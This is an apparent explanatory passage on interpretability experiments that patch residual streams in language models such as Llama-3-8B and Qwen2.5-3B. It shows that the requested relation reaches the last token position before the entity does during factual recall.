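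A further test ruled out simple copying of the other prompt's answer. Agarwal inserted the stream from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. The model would answer "Japanese" if it was copying, and "French" if it applied the request for a language to France. At the best layer for transferring relations, 79% to 86% of answers were like "French" and at most 11% were like "Japanese", so the inserted stream was carrying the request for a language. In later layers, answers like "Japanese" were more common than answers like "French".

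Information about the entity is present at the subject in early layers, but it controls the answer only after attention has carried it to the last position, so the entity's late onset doesn't mean that the model identifies it late. In early layers, replacing the residual stream at "France" with the stream at "Japan" changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while replacing the stream at the last position almost never did. In late layers, the pattern was reversed.

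This agrees with the order that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J by blocking attention. It also fits Niwa and colleagues' finding that the relation strongly affects which heads read from the subject, since the relation would have to arrive first to have that effect. Agarwal used short, fixed prompts, so longer texts might behave differently. Some of his eight prompt types also concern grammar or word meanings instead of facts.

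Replacing the whole stream doesn't show which heads are responsible, but the results can help check labels in a new model. If a head supposedly brings the relation to the last position, it should usually act before the layer where the relation starts to control the answer. That layer has to be measured in each model because relative depth doesn't carry over. A head three quarters of the way up Llama-3-8B comes after the entity has taken control of the answer, while a head at the same relative depth in Qwen2.5-3B comes well before that point.
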